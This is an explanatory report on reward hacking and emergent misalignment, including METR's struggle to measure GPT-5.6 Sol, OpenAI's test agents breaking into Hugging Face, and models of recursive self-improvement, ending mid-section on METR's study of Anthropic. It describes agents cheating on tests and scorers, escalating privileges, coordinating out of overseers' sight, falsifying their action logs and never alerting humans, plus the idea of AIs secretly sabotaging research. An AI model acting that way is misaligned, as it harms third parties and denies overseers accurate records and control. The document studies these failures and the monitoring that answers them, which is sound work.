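Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can also behave worse in tests that have nothing to do with programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues, from Anthropic and Redwood Research, reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released its models' weights or the details of their training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the design with open models at the UK AI Security Institute:

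1. The model learns that certain cheats exist. It reads about them either in its instructions or in about 70,000 synthetic documents, which imitate news articles, research papers and blog posts.
2. It practises programming by reinforcement learning, on tasks whose tests the cheats can fool.
3. Once it cheats regularly, the researchers test it in other situations, such as whether it will disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

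As a control, the researchers gave the same training to models that couldn't use the cheats. These are the results for the models that learned to cheat after reading the documents:

| Model | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion weights, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion weights, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion weights, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
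| Olmo, 32 billion weights, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The larger Olmo model scored clearly worse than its control. The comparison is less certain for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted towards bad behaviour. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the test about framing a colleague.

The effect was less consistent than the cheating. Two models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family never learned to cheat from the documents alone. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, but the larger GPT-OSS model's behaviour elsewhere barely changed. In a third set-up, with both the documents and those instructions, that model's misalignment score fell.

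Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic hadn't seen this. Some of the bad behaviour in those two models may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than practising it.

Anthropic reduced the spread by changing the training instructions to permit the cheats, a method called inoculation. The blogger Zvi explains in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that if a model has learned to associate an action with breaking rules, rewarding the action also reinforces rule-breaking in general, and that permitting the action removes this association. He thinks the method is sound but doubts that it will fully work on sufficiently advanced systems.

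Inoculation addresses only the spread from cheating to other behaviour. The cheat still passes the test and earns a reward, so the arithmetic above still applies.

In some runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its written reasoning and then cheated in its answer without mentioning it, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often when they strongly penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, a penalty that DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero.

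### A measurement that cheating spoiled

Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of over 100 programming tasks, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating:

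| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluators exclude the cheating attempts.

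Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures skill at beating the test. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

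Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR used other evidence to choose between these figures. Other test scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post, but METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

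### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find the limits of its models' hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

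Many of the tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. But some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation give this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reach the internet |
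| June 27 | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to an ExploitGym run but decide that they needn't stop it |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity brings the service down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
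| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates an alert, finds the connection and announces it |

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

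The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some internal data, including four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

The message board gave the agents a shared memory. OpenAI had designed each test run to start fresh and leave nothing behind, but agents whose runs were ending could now pass their notes to other agents. This created a second feedback loop inside the test, which didn't require changing the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone.

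### A mistake about the scorer

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained them. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check this.

The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face attack grew out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The researchers had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The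 main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and calls it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. The percentages are also rough, because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident.

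Some agents lowered their own chances of success to help the others. For example, they ran experiments that could crash their own test run because the results might be useful to the group. The task instructions didn't include this. One researcher suggested that the behaviour came from OpenAI training the agents to collaborate, but the investigators didn't examine how training had shaped the agents' behaviour.

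Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

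At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. Their reasoning was nearly always about the automated scorer and seldom about hiding things from people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the records OpenAI gave them. These may be different logs.

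### How OpenAI found out, and what it paused

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. It locked the remaining agents out on July 13, although most had already stopped running. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. On July 20 it found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced some of those login details after the attack.

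OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. One of its teams had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand the significance of these discoveries. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

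The company stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down all but one version of the family of research models involved, and it found and stopped that version six days later. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

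The incident wasn't the only reason for tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. (A later section covers such thresholds and the pauses that followed.)

OpenAI now requires its monitoring software to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. The agents don't wait for human approval before they act. The July attack took days to develop, so a 30-minute limit would have been short enough if the monitor had recognised the problem.

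### Weak containment or a learned habit?

One explanation is that the agents cheated, as test-takers often do, and OpenAI failed to contain them. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which supports the report's account. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

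The agents also don't seem to have meant to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

The other explanation is that the models had learned to treat the verifier, and everything around it, as part of the problem to solve. Their training history supports this. In May, an agent that couldn't open the links in an ordinary spreadsheet task tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Another had to make a post on a test website show a certain time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found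 that such probing and serious cases of forbidden communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

This would explain why OpenAI achieved so little by erasing the messages in early July. The agent that started the main board on July 8 didn't know about any earlier one, but its model had trained while agents were using such a board, and the habit remained in the model's weights.

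Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in programming tests run by METR rather than OpenAI, and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled the markers that its check relied on. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were doing more than looking for answers, because they went on to study and attack the scorer after they had the flags.

On this evidence, both explanations are partly right, because training led so many agents to try and weak isolation let them get as far as they did. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging but comes from preliminary experiments. It would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a message from one agent was enough to start the board.

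The evidence doesn't show how general the habit is. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Giving the same models hard but solvable tasks and counting how often they still attack the scorer would also help.

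OpenAI plans to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, giving up earns nothing, and a cheat has a 10% chance of passing. Cheating earns 0.1 points on average, so it is better than giving up. If stopping earned 0.3 points, it would be better than cheating on an impossible task. But a model with a 20% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also earn more on average by calling it impossible. The reward therefore works only if the verifier can identify which tasks are broken, and OpenAI hadn't known this about many of its own tasks.

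Such training could also make the problem harder to detect. The agents in July stated in their reasoning that they were cheating, which made it possible to reconstruct the events. METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring for this reason, and it credits OpenAI with not training models to make their reasoning look better. If a future model cheated far less overtly, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

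## Conditions under which AI research would sustain its own acceleration

The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned from one another during a single test. A much larger feedback loop forms when AI systems help with the research that produces the next AI systems, which can then help more. This is called recursive self-improvement, although some people reserve the term for fully automated research. I. J. Good expected it to lead to an intelligence explosion. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

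Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They collected estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling each year, and that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI progress would therefore lose some of its current speed if companies stopped hiring and adding computing capacity.

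### Elasticities and the threshold of one

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input grows by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

The basic model connects three quantities:

- **Algorithmic efficiency** measures how little computing developers need to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.
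- **Capability** depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute.
- **Discoveries** are the improvements that researchers, helped by existing models, add to algorithmic efficiency each year.

Better algorithms affect later discoveries in two ways. They have a direct effect, which is positive if old ideas lead to new ones and negative if researchers have used up the easy ideas. They also make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers discover more. This path has two steps, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

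(effect of existing algorithms on discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discoveries) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, researchers have to make discoveries twice as large to keep the same percentage growth. If doubling the efficiency more than doubles the size of the discoveries, growth speeds up.

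Here are two cases with invented numbers. They differ only in how much capable models help with research.

| | Case below 1 | Case above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing algorithms → discoveries | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Algorithms → capability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Capability → discoveries | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 |
| Months for the first four doublings of efficiency | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 |

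In the case below 1, AI still helps with research, and efficiency still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the case above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 64 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth like this, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

No real process could follow that curve to the end. The twentieth doubling would take about a week, less than the 198 hours DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that these models leave out the time each pass through the loop takes. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

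### What could weaken the loop

The elasticities can change over time, so a loop might exceed the threshold for a while and then fall below it because something other than AI capability has become scarce.

The need for human labour may be one limit on this acceleration. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of them. If the AI works four times as fast as a person, the project takes 40 hours. If it works sixteen times as fast, the project takes 25 hours, and however fast it becomes, the project still takes at least 20. Further increases in speed therefore save less and less time, unless AI also learns to do the remaining work, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing.

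Computing power could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. If they could choose better experiments, they might need fewer chips, but an attempt to measure how far labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

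New algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

With compute at 10, raising algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising them further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

Researchers disagree most about data. Some think most algorithmic progress consists of better data, while others think better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the same data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can write mathematics and programming problems and keep those whose answers pass a check. If the loop speeds up, data might therefore run short mainly in fields without such checks.

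This could lead to a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. Even progress in optimisation may come in spurts, because some gains have a ceiling. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, so AI might find such gains quickly and then run out.

More capable models earn more money, which buys more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. In the extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these revenue loops add to the strength of the research loop. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loops 0.5 (numbers invented for illustration), neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, which is the only one they calibrated.

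### The 15% threshold

The effect of capability on research is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks into one score per model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 added 6.5 ECI points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one point corresponds to roughly a 15% gain in efficiency (1 ÷ 6.5).
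2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should in time produce 15% more efficiency.
3. One ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to bring about another point.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have to become 15% more productive when the company switched to the newer model.

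To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

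Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful. To use another invented split, if the first ten points had raised productivity 1.5-fold and the last six had produced the rest of the increase, the gain per point would have been 4% over the first ten and 18% over the last six.

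The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and their formula gives a different threshold for each, if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, the figure in their calibration) | 15% |
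| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a higher estimate) | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore mild evidence that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration. The authors call the calibration very rough and don't rule out that this could change soon.

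### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people that each patient infects. An outbreak grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. For AI research, the number is

R = χa ÷ σ

Here, a is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity if nothing limited it. χ is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that remains after testing, review, training and deployment. σ is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

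With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. These are illustrative values, not estimates. When research is fast compared with the length of a development cycle, each cycle multiplies the extra progress from an improvement by about R. An improvement of 1 unit then leads to further gains of about 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 units over the next three cycles, so its effect fades.

Now suppose the company reviews AI-written changes faster, which raises χ to 0.8. R becomes 1.2, and the successive gains are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. The AI is no more capable than before, but more of its work reaches the next model. Burtsev points out that people can stay in such a loop, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

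In the basic model, hiring more staff or buying more chips doesn't change R, because it speeds up discoveries but also brings the harder problems sooner. It can change R if it relieves a bottleneck. For example, if a shortage of chips were delaying tests of AI-written proposals, more chips would raise χ.

Amplification can also end by itself. Suppose that x is the progress made so far towards the limit of current methods, from 0 to 1, and that σ = 2 ÷ (1 − x). If χa stays at 2.4, R falls as x rises:

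| Progress, x | Difficulty, σ | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 2.22 | 1.08 |
| 0.17 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.60 |

The loop stops amplifying improvements at x ≈ 0.17, far below the limit of 1. A breakthrough could restart the amplification. If a new method raised the limit to 1.5 at that point, σ would drop to 1.5 and R would rise to 1.6.

AI companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 alone, and an improvement at one also leads to gains 0.4 times as large at the other. Equal improvements at both then lead to gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large at each, so the pair is above the threshold even though neither company is alone. Measuring R inside a single company could miss this.

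### Fast progress doesn't reveal which side of the threshold a loop is on

A company that doubles its staff and chips every year can make rapid progress even with R at 0.75. But a loop with R at 1.05 takes about 14 cycles to double the effect of an improvement, or seven years at half a year per cycle. At first, no one could distinguish it from ordinary progress.

Burtsev simulated several cases in which χ rises with capability. In these simulations, AGI means broad human-level competence and is set halfway to the limit of current methods, while superintelligence is set four fifths of the way there.

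| Potential gain, a | Does R exceed 1? | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | No | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Slightly, for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | Yes, by a wide margin | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match a survey of experts and the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour. But the second row shows that feedback too weak to amplify itself can still save decades. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure how much one generation of AI helps build the next and how much harder new improvements have become. The slope of a benchmark graph combines those effects with the effect of spending, so it can't replace these measurements.

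### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, but not to jump suddenly to superintelligence without a conceptual breakthrough.

Part of Naam's evidence is a gap between benchmarks and real research. On OpenAI's own research tasks, models succeeded without help 86% of the time when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and the July results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges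 that the two kinds of tasks differ.

He also compares how much more OpenAI's researchers use AI with how much more research they do. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold and lines of code per engineer about 7-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold over the 2025 average. Most of the extra output evidently didn't turn into extra experiments.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a much smaller shortfall, since the 15% threshold is only 1.7 times their 9% gain per ECI point. The choice of evidence could explain much of the difference. If research productivity had risen 1.6-fold over their 16 ECI points, instead of fourfold, the gain would be about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold. This comparison is rough because the 1.6 comes from a different company and period. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of research, because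 if AI helps people choose better experiments, they may learn more without running many more.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion have more direct replies. Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic (the next section examines that study). He also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. On that view, today's results are weak evidence of how strong the loop will be in two years.

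This seems to be the best reply to Naam, because he describes the loop's present strength, which both sides expect to change. If that strength doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would close in 2.3 years and a tenfold one in 3.3. The gap might never close if new ideas get harder to find as fast as models improve. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

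Running more copies of a model won't necessarily close the gap either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reports that adding agents lets a company solve more problems at once, but that the benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly. The Hugging Face incident is a partial counterexample, since agents that shared notes probably got further than any of them could have alone.

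### From acceleration to danger

Faster research isn't dangerous in itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to raise the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because sudden gains in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place. The argument can be set out in three premises:

1. AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.
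2. Human oversight doesn't speed up by as much.
3. Faults that oversight misses pass to the successors.

If all three hold, each generation can do more than the last while carrying faults that no one has found.

The argument needs research to speed up enough to outpace oversight, which doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. *Rebooting the Singularity* gives a philosophical defence of the idea that AI progress will become very rapid once AI can contribute to AI research. It concludes that a weak version of this idea is nearly as worrying for safety as a strong one. Burtsev's simulations also support this conclusion, because AI reached both levels earlier even when R stayed below 1. So even if Naam is right about the explosion, research could still outpace oversight.

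In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and stop. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. But they warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A constant gap isn't necessarily safe. Neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, so the gap is a way to organise questions rather than a measurement.

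The premise also conflicts with the one before it if the company requires people to fully review every change before it goes through. Suppose reviewers can check 100 changes a week, and AI systems go from proposing 80 to proposing 240. Then 140 of them have to wait, and research can't get ahead of oversight because oversight limits its speed. In Burtsev's terms, the queue lowers χ. Oversight falls behind only if the company lets changes through unchecked or checks them less carefully.

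Companies have a reason to do that. In the worked example, faster review raised R from 0.75 to 1.2, so a company that reviews carefully can lose its acceleration while competitors go ahead. AI could do some of the reviewing, but an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks, as in self-verification.

The Hugging Face incident gives this premise some support, because OpenAI missed early warnings. But the company failed to use information and tools it already had, so the incident doesn't show how oversight would change if research went several times faster.

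Faults can pass to a model's successors through training data, as in Zhou and colleagues' loop, or through habits stored in the weights, as with OpenAI's agents and their message boards. But faults don't always survive. DeepSeek could correct R1-Zero's hard-to-read style when it trained R1, because anyone reading the output would notice the problem.

Inherited faults build up if developers catch too few of them. Suppose a model has 100 faults, each new generation adds 30, and testers remove 60% of the inherited ones. The count falls to 70, 58 and 53 over the next three generations, and levels off at 50. If shorter testing removes only 20%, the count rises to 110, 118 and 124, and levels off at 150. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all faults are equally serious and equally easy to find. The problem would be worse if a model hid faults during testing, because the faults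 that remained would tend to be the ones that testing can't find.

### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The argument so far assumes that AI systems will help build stronger successors. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that many of them would have good reason not to. He reasons that if people should worry that a more capable AI might pursue the wrong goals, the AI that creates it should worry too. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

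He argues that an AI can't simply copy its goals into a successor, because training may have given it goals that differ from its reward. Suppose an AI is rewarded for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal, because that is how it makes them. It then trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster, and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but it doesn't share the first AI's goal and competes with it for metal.

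Something similar happened in an experiment where a program earned rewards for opening chests and had to collect keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training. When researchers later put the program in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Salib concludes that an AI would hold back from building a successor until it could make sure the successor shared its goals. The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, improving AI is harder, and aligning a successor is the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, a few can advance the technology, and no one has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

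The best reply is that the loop can run without AI systems wanting anything. Companies decide what to build and can direct models to do the work. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training because Google gave it that task. Salib concedes in a footnote that people might improve AI using systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger. He excludes it because he is answering the classic argument, in which an AI pursues self-improvement for its own purposes.

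An AI that worried about its successor's goals could still improve itself in ways that leave its own goals unchanged. Salib considers two, faster hardware and extra copies. He thinks that better hardware carries fairly little risk for the AI, but that people would probably notice it building a chip factory, and that copies might compete with the original. Neither objection applies to better tools, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its tools and instructions without changing its language model's weights.

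Salib's argument complicates the third premise, since a successor may develop new faults instead of inheriting old ones. This would hardly help its developers, who would have to find faults they had never seen before.

An AI's reluctance also wouldn't necessarily make people safer. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. He thinks this might save people from a race they can't stop themselves. But developers would then have models that secretly sabotage their work, and they couldn't be sure the models would sabotage only research they considered dangerous.

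## METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build the next ones. This loop has the same four parts as the smaller loops. Claude proposes code and experiments. The environment is the company's software and the chips that run its experiments. The verifier consists of automated tests, benchmark scores and the engineers who review changes. The company keeps what passes, either in its code or in the data and methods that go into the next model.

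People still set the questions. For example, an engineer might ask Claude why a training run has become unstable. Claude could read the logs, suggest three causes, write a test for each and run the tests overnight. The engineer would then decide whether the result is convincing and whether to change the training. The models of growth in the previous section depend on how much such help speeds up progress, which outsiders mostly had to guess until late 2026.

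### Anthropic's own figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared code base in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

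Tom's Hardware reports two results that depend less on volume. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But as with AlphaEvolve's matrix code, a large speedup in one piece of code may save only a little of the total training time.

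In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a form of self-verification. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. If the rating model always doubled Claude's share, the true figures would be under 0.5% and 13%, and the proportional growth would be the same. But if the rating models overstated Claude's share more over time, that bias would account for part of the measured growth.

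Tom's Hardware notes that no outsider has audited the June figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that eight times as much code means coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude writes 40 lines where a person would have written 10, eight times as much code is only twice as much work. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

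### What METR could see and what it could publish

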